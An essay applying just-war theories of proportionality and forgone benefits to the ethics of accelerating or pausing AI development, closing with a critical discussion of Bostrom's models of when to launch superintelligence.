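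In *Distributing Death in Humanitarian Interventions*, Christie (2017) questions whether the distinction can work in war at all. Someone has to judge who is expected to benefit. If this depends on the intervening army's beliefs, people could lose some of their protection because the army is mistaken. If it depends on objective probabilities, a well-meaning army could still wrong people by misjudging who stands to gain.

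Timing raises another problem for McMahan's view. A war that protects a village overall may require an air strike that will almost certainly kill some of the villagers. McMahan says that they had reason to want the war when it began, knowing that it might include such strikes. Christie asks why that moment should be decisive. One minority might expect to benefit when the war begins, and another only after several years of fighting. If the reasons people had in the past still count, one could go back further, to a time when nobody knew who would need rescuing. Everyone would then have had reason to accept a policy of minimising harm to innocent people, whether they were beneficiaries or bystanders. McMahan could answer that a war is a single undertaking in a way that all possible rescues are not, but he would still have to explain why people's prospects at its start determine who counts as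 a beneficiary throughout.

### What the public would accept

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war that Iran had started by attacking a US warship. The United States could fight on to Tehran and lose 20,000 soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender with a nuclear strike on the city of Mashhad. About 56 per cent of respondents who were told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians preferred it, as did 48 per cent of those who were told it would kill 2 million. Close to 60 per cent of each group said they would approve if the president ordered it. In another group, around two-thirds preferred a conventional bombing that would kill 100,000 people.

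| Source of the figure | Foreign civilians killed | Lives saved | Killed per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most permissive view that McMahan considers | 3 | 1 fellow citizen | 3 |
| McMahan's restrictive view | 1 | 5 or 6 civilians | About 0.2 |
| Hurka | n | Rather more than n + 1 soldiers | Less than 1 |
| Iran survey, lower toll | 100,000 | 20,000 soldiers | 5 |
| Iran survey, higher toll | 2 million | 20,000 soldiers | 100 |

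The survey figures aren't directly comparable with the philosophers', because the strike on Mashhad would kill civilians deliberately. That ought to make people more reluctant, so the results suggest that many Americans would accept even more deaths as a side effect. But the respondents' own soldiers were at risk, and a poll in Mashhad would presumably come out differently. Widespread approval also can't show that the strike would be right, just as it couldn't justify conquest.

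McMahan's restrictive figure also rests on ordinary judgements, and most people who think a trolley must be diverted from at least five people to justify killing one would probably reject that ratio in war. They need a reason to treat the cases differently, and McMahan thinks the only promising one is that some enemy civilians share responsibility for their country's wrongdoing, but that could not justify killing the children of Mashhad.

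### Which case AI development resembles

Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill are bystanders, so their deaths must count in full and the stricter standard applies. In a world of eight billion people, a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If the five-to-one ratio carries over from certain deaths to risks, a developer would have to prevent about 400 million deaths to justify imposing that risk.

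But many of the same people might also benefit. On McMahan's definition, a lower overall risk of harm would make them expected beneficiaries, but higher incomes would not. Suppose that fast development adds two percentage points to everyone's chance of dying in the next decade, while better treatment cuts that chance by ten points for a patient with heart disease and by a tenth of a point for a healthy child. The patient is an expected beneficiary, but the child is not.

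In the prison case, soldiers could direct the danger towards people who stood to gain from the rescue. A developer cannot direct a global catastrophe towards heart patients and away from children, so the patient's gain does not make it fair to endanger the child. If nearly everyone were an expected beneficiary, the case for a lower standard would be much better, since McMahan allows that equal benefits may offset harms to the same people. But Christie's question about whose expectations count is especially awkward here. A developer's confidence that its systems are safe and will cure diseases does not make anyone a beneficiary, and nobody knows the true probabilities. (Whether people would have to consent to such a shared risk is a separate question.)

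The comparison with soldiers also fails because the burden of caution can fall on different people. AI developers chose their work and are paid for it, so it seems fair to expect them to give up revenue to avoid endangering others. But while NATO's pilots take on the risk themselves when they fly lower, much of the burden of slower AI development could fall on patients, who did not choose it any more than the child chose to face a catastrophe.

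## Which forgone benefits may count at all

If AI development slows down, some people will wait longer for cures and others for higher incomes. These losses are real, but avoiding them may not help to justify endangering other people. Philosophers have debated this mostly in relation to war, which sometimes ends a recession or speeds up an invention as well as stopping an aggressor. A benefit is *relevant* if it can count towards justifying harm. On the *restrictive view*, only some kinds of benefit are relevant, and the others don't count at all, however large they are. On the *permissive view*, all benefits are relevant, though some count for much less than others.

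### Hurka's restrictive view

In *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, Hurka argues that some of the good a war would do cannot help justify it. He rejects simply weighing all the good against all the harm, which is close to the just war theorist James Turner Johnson's requirement that the total good outweigh the total evil. Hurka imagines a country that has a just cause for war and is also in a recession, which the war would end, as the Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s. If the war would otherwise do too much harm to be justified, Hurka thinks the economic boom cannot justify it. He says the same about a war that would speed up the development of nuclear power or please soldiers who are bored with training. *Proportionality and Necessity* adds the example of a war that would inspire great art.

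The recession is a better test than the case of the bored soldiers, which proves little because anyone who counts the soldiers' pleasure can still say that it weighs almost nothing against a death. A depression ruins many lives, so if ending one counts for nothing, the reason cannot be that the gain is small.

Hurka's explanation is that only the goods contained in a war's just causes are relevant. Some causes, such as resisting an invasion or stopping a genocide, are *sufficient* to justify a war by themselves. Others are *contributing* causes, which add to the case only once a sufficient cause exists. Hurka thinks it would have been wrong to invade Afghanistan in 2001 just to end the Taliban's oppression of women. But the Taliban were also sheltering terrorists, which was a sufficient cause, and the benefit to Afghan women then helped make the war proportionate. He compares this to criminal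 punishment. A court may not imprison an innocent man because he is likely to commit a crime, but once he has committed one, it may lengthen his sentence to prevent another.

Economic goods can also be contributing causes. Hurka thinks that if a country lawfully stops exporting its oil and this pushes the world into recession, preventing the recession does nothing to justify a war. But if Iraq had occupied Saudi Arabia as well as Kuwait in 1990 and used its control of their oil to drive up the price, protecting the world economy would have strengthened the case for driving Iraq out.

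This is puzzling, because ending a recession and lowering the price of oil are both economic goods. *Proportionality and Necessity* suggests that the difference lies in how the war produces them. The recession ends because the government spends money on weapons, which are only a means to victory. The oil price falls because the occupation ends, which is the just cause itself. Hurka tentatively proposes that some goods count if they result from achieving the just cause, but not if they result only from the means.

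| Gain from a war | What produces it | Does it count for Hurka? |
|---|---|---|
| The end of a recession | Military spending | No |
| A lower oil price | The end of an unjust occupation | Yes |
| Peace between Israel and the Palestinians, through contacts made while building the 1991 coalition against Iraq | The means of fighting | No |
| The same peace, because Iraq stops paying the families of suicide bombers | The end of support for terrorism | Yes |
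| Citizens' pleasure in their victory | The achievement of the just cause | No |

The test fits many people's judgements about the recession and the oil price, but the two routes to peace make it look less plausible. The same people would survive either way, and it is hard to see why it should matter to them whether a coalition meeting or a halted payment saved them. The test is also not enough by itself, because Hurka excludes the citizens' pleasure (last row) whatever produces it.

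Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, offers a deeper reason to care about how a benefit comes about. In his example, a surgeon has promised his wife that he will be home by six, and can keep his promise only by driving through town at 200 miles an hour. He knows he may kill a pedestrian, but reasons that he could then use the pedestrian's organs to save a patient who will die without a transplant. Rodin thinks saving the patient cannot offset the danger to pedestrians, because the surgeon would be relying on a victim's death to justify his driving. If he were instead speeding to get his wife, also a surgeon, to a lifesaving operation, that patient's life could count. Rodin concludes that unintended harm can be offset only by the good effects of what the agent sets out to achieve.

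That principle would exclude the end of the recession if the government went to war for some other reason. But the explanation behind the principle doesn't justify excluding that benefit. The surgeon's patient benefits from the pedestrian's death, whereas a wartime economy recovers because factories receive orders, and would recover just as well if the weapons killed no bystanders. Rodin has a good reason to exclude benefits that come from the victims' deaths, but not to exclude every side benefit of a harmful act.

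### Counting only what people have a right to

According to *Proportionality in cyberwar and just war theory* (2023), an article on when states may use cyberattacks, Christopher Eberle instead counts a good only if people have a right to it, and an evil only if inflicting it wrongs someone. This explains why protecting Afghan women counts even though a war could not be fought for that alone. It also excludes art, entertainment and new technology, because Eberle thinks people have no right to them.

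Eberle's test is hard to apply in practice because people disagree about what rights there are. The article cites Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone a right to enjoy the arts and share in the benefits of science. If that is a genuine moral right, the test counts some of the goods Eberle wants to exclude.

Eberle's list of harms also seems too short. For example, he ignores the grief of a guilty soldier's family because the soldier's death doesn't wrong them. The article responds with a case in which a culpable attacker can be killed in two ways and would suffer equally either way. A shot to the head would disfigure her and distress her family, while poison would not. Surely one should use the poison, so the family's distress must count for something. Eberle could answer that a consideration can break a tie without being able to make a killing right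 or wrong. That would save his view of proportionality, but judgments of necessity would then have to include goods and harms that proportionality leaves out.

### The permissive view

*Proportionality in cyberwar and just war theory* proposes counting every harm and benefit but giving them different weights, unlike Johnson's simple sum. Harm that an agent directly does to innocent people weighs more than harm the agent merely fails to prevent. The weights also depend on whether the people harmed are liable or have consented, and whether those who benefit have a fair claim to the benefit. A gain to someone who has acted wrongly may even count against an act.

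One of the article's examples is radar. If the Allies could have foreseen that fighting the Second World War would lead to radar, and that radar would greatly benefit later generations, this would have been one reason to fight. (Britain already had radar stations when the war began, but the example can be restated in terms of the war speeding up radar's development.) Such an advance seems to be a reason to do some things. Whether it can be a reason to kill is harder to judge from this example, because stopping Nazi Germany was enough to justify the war without it.

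The article makes a better case against Hurka's treatment of money. Hurka counts economic harm against a war but does not count economic gain in its favour, and describes this as a thumb on one side of the scale. The article objects that nobody can tell whether a war harms the economy overall without counting the gains too. For instance, a campaign against rebels in a border region may be very expensive but also stop them from stealing minerals. The article reports that Hurka later accepted part of this objection, allowing economic gains to cancel economic losses but not to count beyond that.

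Suppose the campaign costs the economy $50 billion. If it also brings in $40 billion, Hurka can count a net loss of $10 billion against it. If it brings in $60 billion, he can't count the $10 billion surplus in its favor. According to the article, there is no reason to stop counting benefits once they cancel the economic costs, but there may be one. The surplus would have to make up for deaths, and someone can consistently think that money can make up for lost money but not for deaths.

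Another argument starts from measures that hardly harm anyone, such as tracing an attacker through a computer network. Jeff McMahan and Robert McKim wrote in 1993 that almost any good effect could count in favour of a sufficiently benign alternative to war. The article asks why a different standard should apply when a measure does serious harm, since serious harm already receives more weight. A defender of the restrictive view can reply that weights don't capture the whole objection. However heavily one weighs a death, some amount of money will outweigh it unless a further rule prevents this. The article doesn't settle this point, because it leaves aside whether many small gains can together outweigh a grave harm.

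Governments might abuse a test that lets them count every benefit. The article replies that the permissive view describes the ideal standard, and that real governments, which make mistakes and bend rules, should need a more serious cause before they act. It adds that they might have to count fewer kinds of benefits in practice, so that the prospect of profit doesn't tempt them to overlook the harm, but that this probably won't be necessary. So a person could accept the permissive view in theory and still want decision-makers who stand to gain to follow something like Hurka's rule.

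### McMahan's change of mind

In 2004 and 2005, McMahan held a stricter position than Hurka's. He argued that only certain goals can justify a war, so it "makes no sense" to let any other good effect help justify one. Hurka called this the No Sense Argument. McMahan (2014) explains in *Proportionality and Just Cause* why he has given up the argument.

One mistake was to assume that each good must be important enough to justify killing by itself. Suppose a government censors the press, rigs elections, forces people into jobs and jails dissenters for short periods. Its leaders might not be liable to be killed to end any one of these wrongs, but they might be liable to be killed to end them all.

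The more important mistake was to treat everyone harmed by a war alike. A man is liable to defensive harm only because he is responsible for some threat, so his liability can justify harming him only to avert that threat. Rodin agrees, and gives the example of an attacker whose organs could save a sick patient. The patient's need doesn't make the attacker liable to more harm. For the same reason, a bounty on the man with the knife cannot make him liable to be shot when the woman could jump.

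Harm to people who are not liable needs a lesser-evil justification, and McMahan now thinks other gains can sometimes contribute to one. Suppose American entry into the Second World War would have made some Americans poorer and others far richer. He thinks the gains could have outweighed the losses, even if the winners never compensated the losers. He also thinks the winners and losers can be citizens of different countries, so large gains to French civilians could outweigh hardship among British civilians.

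This example shows only that money can outweigh money. McMahan still agrees with Hurka that some good effects of war cannot offset certain types of harm at all, and he thinks others count for less than achieving the just cause. He says the weight of these effects depends mainly on whether it is fair for some people to suffer so that others can benefit, but he doesn't list which effects count. His position could therefore allow economic and medical gains to count in cases that involve bystanders, but he doesn't say that higher incomes could ever justify killing them.

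Unrelated benefits can help to justify harming an innocent neighbour. They may also count when the victim is a murderer, but only towards justifying harm beyond what he is liable to. If the woman shoots him when he is liable only to a lesser harm, the excess can still have a lesser-evil justification, and her cousin's life may count towards it. But saving her cousin has to be substantially more important than avoiding the excess harm, as it would if the victim were a bystander. Saving one cousin would probably not be enough to justify killing the murderer.

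Frances Kamm, whose work prompted McMahan's article, would let an unrelated benefit help justify harm that a just cause requires, but not additional harm done to obtain the benefit. Suppose it is proportionate to kill up to 100 civilians as a side effect of achieving a just cause, but the only available attack will kill 110 and also happen to save 200 others. Kamm tentatively thinks that the soldiers may attack, as long as saving the 200 is not their aim. But if they could achieve their cause by killing only 100, they may not kill ten more people to save the 200.

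McMahan agrees that the additional deaths are harder to justify when the just cause doesn't require them. But if it would be permissible to kill ten people in a separate act that saved 200, he sees no reason why doing both at once should be wrong. Hurka (2014), in *Kamm on Intention and Proportionality in War*, also finds Kamm too strict, and argues that aims such as disarming an aggressor can justify harm beyond what the original cause requires. He would presumably not say this of a stronger economy, which is neither a sufficient nor a contributing cause.

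### When an opportunity cost counts

The recession and radar cases concern good that the harmful act itself would do. Oberman (2017), in *War and poverty*, asks about the good a country could have done with the money it spent on a war. Hurka does not count such opportunity costs, for example the aid to Africa that the money spent on the Gulf War could have funded.

Oberman imagines a country that has lost a worthless strip of land to an invader and also faces famine. Recovering the land in a long war would kill 1,000 of its citizens, which would be disproportionate. Its ministers propose to buy modern weapons and win quickly with few casualties, but the country could then not import food, and a million people would starve. If 1,000 deaths are too many, a million must be too. Yet the shorter war would pass a test that counts only the deaths caused by the fighting.

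A rich country that fights to recover its territory could have used the money to buy everyone in the world a new television, but that is no objection to the war. Oberman argues that an opportunity cost counts only if the country had a duty to provide the good, as it does with food for its citizens but not with televisions.

This answers Hurka's worry that anyone who counts opportunity costs must require governments to always do the most good they can. McMahan could also condemn the shorter war, though not as disproportionate or unnecessary. The two therefore disagree mainly about where the objection belongs in the theory.

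Oberman's test could also apply to what people lose when somebody chooses the less harmful option. If a state owes its citizens treatment for a disease, it must count a delay in that treatment as a loss, whereas delaying a luxury deprives nobody of anything they were owed. The result would be close to Eberle's view, though Oberman applies the test only to the costs of war.

### A cost, or a benefit not received?

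Suppose that the average income in a country is $50,000, and that in five years it would be $60,000 with fast AI development and $53,000 with slow development. Slow development brings a gain of $3,000 compared with today, but a loss of $7,000 compared with fast development. Whether to call the missing $7,000 a cost or a benefit not received depends on the *baseline*, the situation we compare the outcome with.

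Theorists of war need a baseline too, because a country that doesn't fight will do something else. One proposal is to compare the war with whatever the country would most likely have done instead. McMahan objects that a country might otherwise have committed genocide, and almost any war would look proportionate next to that. Hurka therefore considers only morally permissible alternatives.

*Proportionality and Necessity* adds a second restriction, that a war should be compared with the least beneficial alternative that is permitted. This is meant to handle a case in which two countries are considering identical wars. If they stay at peace, one will spend the money on its poor and the other will cut taxes for the rich. It would be strange if the first country's generosity made its war harder to justify.

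McMahan thinks this baseline counts too much in war's favor. Suppose the worst thing a country may permissibly do instead of going to war is collect debts from poor countries, and that it won't collect them if it goes to war. Hurka's baseline would count the uncollected debts as a benefit of the war, to be weighed against the bystanders it kills. McMahan prefers to count only the effects that the defensive act causes, and to ignore what the country would otherwise have done.

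The baseline matters most to someone who, like Hurka, counts economic losses but not economic gains. If a developer does nothing, no system is built, so the higher incomes that would result from building one are gains. If a regulator does nothing, the developer proceeds, so the income that people lose through a compulsory delay is an economic harm. The same $7,000 therefore seems to be irrelevant when the developer decides whether to hurry but relevant when the regulator decides whether to stop the developer.

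One reply is that people have no claim to income that others can earn for them only by endangering bystanders. A regulator who stops a factory from poisoning a river doesn't have to treat the factory's lost profits as an injury. But this reply assumes that the danger is unjustified, which the comparison was supposed to decide. The problem is less serious on the permissive view, because the $7,000 counts whether losing it is called a harm or a forgone benefit. The label might still affect how much it counts, since many people think preventing a harm is more important than providing an equal benefit.

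A delayed cure is harder to dismiss as merely a benefit not received, because a patient who dies waiting for it ends up worse off than she is now, even though the delay didn't cause her disease. McMahan also doubts that the distinction between preventing harm and providing benefits can exclude the benefits altogether. Saving someone's life largely means letting her go on enjoying good things, and it is clearly permissible to hurt her to save her life.

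Even on the restrictive view, some financial losses count. Hurka says that an army must often accept more casualties or expense to spare civilians, but that nobody can require it to sacrifice hundreds of soldiers or spend billions of dollars to save a few civilians. An AI developer could similarly argue that a gentler option is too expensive if it requires billions of dollars of additional testing, but not if it costs the developer billions in sales of an unrelated product. This distinction is awkward, because both losses leave the developer with the same amount of money.

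### A system that prevents pandemics

Imagine an AI system that can detect new viruses and design vaccines against them. It would also find cures for unrelated diseases and raise incomes. The developer can release it now or spend two more years making it safer. To see what depends on the choice of view, suppose that releasing it now would have these effects, compared with waiting:

- 1 million more expected deaths from an AI catastrophe
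- 3 million fewer expected deaths from pandemics
- 4 million fewer expected deaths from unrelated diseases
- higher incomes, partly because there would be fewer lockdowns and partly because the system would automate office work

The figures are invented. Suppose also that nobody is liable, that preventing pandemics serves as the just cause, and that the developer must save five lives for each bystander it kills, a ratio taken from the trolley case. The developer then needs benefits worth 5 million lives.

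| View | Do the unrelated cures count? | Do the higher incomes count? | Must the developer wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurka | No | Only those due to fewer lockdowns | Yes, unless those incomes are worth 2 million lives |
| Eberle | Only if patients have a right to them | Only if people have a right to them | Yes, unless patients have a right to the cures |
| McMahan | Yes, perhaps at a discount | Perhaps not against deaths | No, if the cures count for at least half |
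| Permissive view | Yes, with a suitable weight | Yes, with a suitable weight | No, if the cures and incomes together are worth 2 million lives |

On Hurka's view, the developer can count only 3 million lives against the danger, plus whatever the avoided lockdowns are worth, so it probably has to wait. If the cures count in full, the total rises to 7 million and the developer may go ahead. If they count for half, the total is exactly 5 million. On the permissive view, if the cures counted for slightly less than half, the decision would depend on the incomes, so someone who accepts that view still has to say how much money is worth a life.

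The developer could try to avoid this dispute by describing its purpose more broadly. If it set out to prevent deaths from disease, not just from pandemics, the cures are part of its purpose and Hurka's restriction no longer seems to exclude them. Rodin's principle would also let them count if the developer aimed at them from the start.

To choose between such descriptions, Oberman includes a detail in the description of a war's purpose only if it is important enough to be worth fighting for. Most people would rescue 101 people from a fire started by lightning before 100 people from a fire started by an arsonist, so he thinks the source of a threat matters little or not at all. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't matter whether a virus or a cancer would have killed someone, so the purpose is to save lives and all 7 million count.

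But a broader purpose also brings in more alternatives. Oberman cites an estimate that the best aid programmes can save a life for $3,000 to $4,000. If releasing the system now would cost $20 billion, the same money could in theory save 5 million people at $4,000 each, without any risk of an AI catastrophe. There may not be that many lives to save at that price, and investors in an AI company may not be willing to pay for malaria nets. Still, a developer who appeals to all the lives its system would save has to compare it with other ways of saving lives, including waiting two years while spending more on existing medicine.

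The verdict can also change if the less harmful option is narrower rather than slower. Suppose the developer could now release a system that worked only on pandemics, prevented the same 3 million deaths and added no risk of catastrophe. The broader system would then cause a million more deaths, and its only additional benefits would be the cures and higher incomes. Hurka and Kamm would both reject it, because preventing pandemics no longer requires the extra danger. McMahan would ask whether the cures alone could justify the danger. At the five-to-one ratio they could not, because they would save only four people for each person killed. On the permissive view, the higher incomes would have to be worth at least another million lives.

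## The case that lives and gains lost to delay can justify riskier AI development

The hypothetical pandemic system would save a few million people, but advocates of fast development usually have a far larger benefit in mind. Superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that would otherwise kill everyone now alive, most of them within a few decades. Even Hurka's restrictive view could count the lives saved if disease and ageing are the threat.

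The investor Marc Andreessen is among those who claim that slowing AI down causes deaths. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, but a year's delay would cause that many deaths only if AI would otherwise have prevented all of them. Delay can also save lives by making extinction less likely, and lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation.

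In defense of the claim that delay causes deaths, one reader of Bostrom's paper compared a government that delays AI to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head and stops him from saving a patient. Another replied that a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure harms nobody. The gunman is the better comparison for a compulsory pause, but in that example the operation endangers only the patient. If it might also kill everyone else in the hospital, stopping the surgeon could be right. Whether delay would cause more deaths overall therefore depends on how much safer AI would become in the meantime and what medicine it would deliver. Bostrom tries to calculate this in his working paper.

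### Surgery or Russian roulette

Critics sometimes compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play goes home safe, but Bostrom argues that humanity has no such option. He prefers to compare humanity to a heart patient who can expect to live for several more months without an operation. Surgery might kill her, or it might give her many more years in better health. She could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but her small daily risk of dying accumulates, and she might die first.

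This is a good answer to anyone who assumes nothing is lost by delay. But if the patient's operation fails, her children and grandchildren live on, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill everyone. Bostrom sets that difference aside by adopting a *person-affecting* perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An *impersonal* perspective also counts everyone who might live later, which makes extinction much worse than the deaths of eight billion people alone. He doesn't claim that the person-affecting perspective is correct, only that it might be one component of a more plausible view and that its implications are worth working out.

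### The basic rule

Suppose that the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never. Let L0 be the average person's remaining life expectancy without it, L1 the same person's life expectancy after a successful launch, and p the chance that launching kills everyone at once. A launch gives each person a 1 − p chance of L1 more years and a p chance of none. It therefore raises life expectancy if

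(1 − p) × L1 > L0

or, rearranged, if p < 1 − L0 ÷ L1.

For L0, Bostrom subtracts the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounds the result to 40 years. For L1, he supposes that rejuvenation would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. People who always faced that risk would live roughly 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). The break-even risk is then 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97 per cent. A 97 per cent risk leaves a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years, which gives 42 expected years, only two more than people have already.

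The rule permits large risks even if nobody cures ageing. The break-even risk is 33 per cent if success adds only 20 years, so that L1 is 60, 11 per cent if it adds five years, and 2.4 per cent if it adds one. Someone who thinks living for 1,400 years is a fantasy therefore can't dismiss the argument on that ground alone. But it is hard to believe that one more year of life would justify a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone.

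The rule compares launching with never launching, so it tests proportionality. A launch could pass it easily and still be unnecessary if waiting would be better.

### How long to wait

Bostrom makes that comparison in his next model. Until launch, people die at a constant rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 40 years, while safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction each year. If that fraction is 10 per cent, a 20 per cent risk falls to 18 per cent after one year and 16.2 per cent after two.

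Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk outweighs the deaths in the meantime. The best moment to launch comes when the risk has dropped to

(m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + r)

where m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the continuous rate at which the risk declines. If safety research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6 per cent. Another year of research at that point would lower the risk by just under two percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people would die during the year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the gain and the loss roughly cancel out.

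| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

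Waits are longest when the initial risk is high and safety research makes slow but not negligible progress. When research is very fast, most of the possible safety gains come early, so there is little reason to keep waiting. A long wait is also hard to justify when research achieves almost nothing, because people die in the meantime and safety barely improves.

The waits would be longer with a more realistic death rate. The model's rate of 2.5 per cent means 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, more than three times the 62 million implied by Bostrom's own daily figure. The model also spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. With the actual rate of just under 0.8 per cent, the threshold at 10 per cent progress drops from 18.6 per cent to about 6 per cent. The death rate would rise as today's population aged,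 so the threshold would rise too. Still, someone facing a 20 per cent risk would probably have to wait most of a decade rather than eight months.

### Impatience, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom then makes three cumulative adjustments. The first is a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, for people who care less about the distant future. It shrinks 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33, and 40 years to about 18, so there is much less to gain from a launch. Next, he supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, which makes launching more attractive. Finally, he gives extra years less value the more years a person already has. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately, and valuing every year equally doesn't explain why.

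The table shows how the adjustments change the break-even risk when the choice is now or never, and how they change the best delay when research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year.

| Model | Break-even risk, now or never | Best delay, initial risk 20% | Best delay, initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
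| Life after launch also twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years also worth less and less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Even with all three adjustments, Bostrom's model recommends launching at a risk of about 18 per cent in the first case and 21 per cent in the second. One reason is that the model still assumes someone fairly willing to take risks. Leaving discounting aside, a person with the preferences in the last row would give up a certain 40 more years of life for a coin toss between dying immediately and living another 102 years. I doubt that most people would take that bet.

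Bostrom also considers *prioritarianism*, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. He thinks it favours launching sooner, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often can't wait long. Suppose success would add 20 years to anyone's life. By the basic rule, a person with eight years left should accept a risk of up to 71 per cent, while a child with 70 years left should accept no more than 22 per cent. Giving priority to the first person therefore favours an earlier launch.

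One objection to launching early is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond that age is not much better than reaching it. On this view, an early launch risks a serious loss for the young and offers the old little, so a longer delay is better. Bostrom suspects that the view confuses age with the frailty and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they are entitled to risk a child's life for a chance to extend their own.

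### Why the paper favours moving fast and then pausing

The models so far assume that developers could launch at any time and that safety research proceeds at a steady pace. Bostrom thinks research would speed up once developers had a finished system that they could study, test under controlled conditions and use to help with the work. Progress would then slow as the easiest problems ran out. In one of his scenarios, a system capable of superintelligence is five years away, and research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for 3.6 months, 25 per cent for the next year, 10 per cent for the five years after that, and 2 per cent from then on.

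If the risk starts at 20 per cent, it falls to 11.8 per cent by the time the system exists. In the model, the best pause is then 3.6 months, which lowers the risk to 8.2 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years, which lowers it to about 15 per cent. In both cases the pause ends just as progress slows.

The model also allows the developer to shorten the first five years. With an initial risk of 20 per cent, the best plan is then to reach the finished system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 10.5 per cent. Under this plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", the launch happens four years sooner than with the short pause alone, but at a slightly higher risk.

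He adds that developers shouldn't fix the length of the pause in advance if they can learn more from tests. In the five-year scenario, when the developer is unsure how dangerous the system is, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In some other scenarios testing shortens the pause, because good results justify an earlier launch. Testing helps only if the people in charge act on the results.

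The advice to hurry depends heavily on the burst of progress at the end, and the 70 per cent rate is an assumption. It also depends on developers being able to stop when they reach the harbour. Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses up its own lead, but he says any lead is currently a matter of months. A longer pause would need a government or an international agreement, and he lists many ways this could go wrong. Research might move to less scrupulous countries or to the military, faster chips might accumulate and make later progress more abrupt, or a temporary ban might become permanent.

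Another reader objected that much of this list describes pauses that fail, which is a reason to design a better pause. That's fair, but a perfectly run pause may not be possible in practice. The same is true of the final pause in Bostrom's own plan. A developer who expects competitive pressure to prevent that pause has much less reason to move fast at the start.

### Whose interests, and which preferences

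Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper measures how long and how well people live but mostly ignores what else they want. He thinks that if you asked an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth taking for the chance to live to 1,000, they would be more likely to dismiss the question as crazy than to answer 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent. He rejects the reply that such people misunderstand their own interests, because he considers it paternalistic. He also complains that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

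Bostrom thinks people's wishes for each other could roughly cancel out, since a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake and they might accept an earlier one for hers. He told readers that the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction. That reply is consistent, but it leaves out what may be the strongest preference for a later launch. He also responded to the question of who should decide, saying that one can analyse a patient's options without taking the choice away from her.

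Häggström also accuses him of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The modest claim does appear in the paper, which says that its analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". The version on the web forum LessWrong also opens with a warning that other important factors would affect the best timeline. But the sentence in the conclusion that calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" has no such qualification, although the same paragraph opens by restricting the analysis to a person-affecting perspective. The working paper also says it "becomes clear" that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, where the forum version has "becomes plausible". Häggström therefore has some grounds for the complaint, although it bears more on how people may use the paper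 than on whether its calculations are right.

Counting only existing people affects the results. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if future generations count. One reader reran his basic timing model for people willing to give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. With an initial risk of 20 per cent, falling by 10 per cent a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6 per cent. Those people would still expect to live for more than 1,000 years. Every launch in the original cases moved back by at least four years, including those that had been immediate.

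Bostrom answered a similar criticism by saying that voters and governments act more as if they care about existing citizens than as if they are neutral between those citizens and all possible future people. That is probably true, but his critic had a good reply: caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. The 10 per cent calculation requires only a modest concern for future people.

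### Killing 97 per cent to extend the lives of 3 per cent

A footnote in the working paper says that p could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. A reader noticed that the basic rule would then approve a launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and gave the other 3 per cent a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The average is 42 years, the same as when everyone faces a 97 per cent chance of death. Almost anyone would think this monstrous. The reader added that a 97 per cent chance of extinction seems even worse, because if 3 per cent were certain to survive, they could at least have children and rebuild.

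Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to say the simple model shows that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable, because the model shows only that life expectancy rises and leaves out diminishing returns and the distribution of benefits. The caveat is reasonable, but the paper's own tables use the heading "Acceptable AI-risk". The more detailed models don't remove the problem. In the timing model, launch occurs at a risk of 18.6 per cent when progress is 10 per cent a year, and the same reasoning would justify killing nearly one person in five to rejuvenate the rest.

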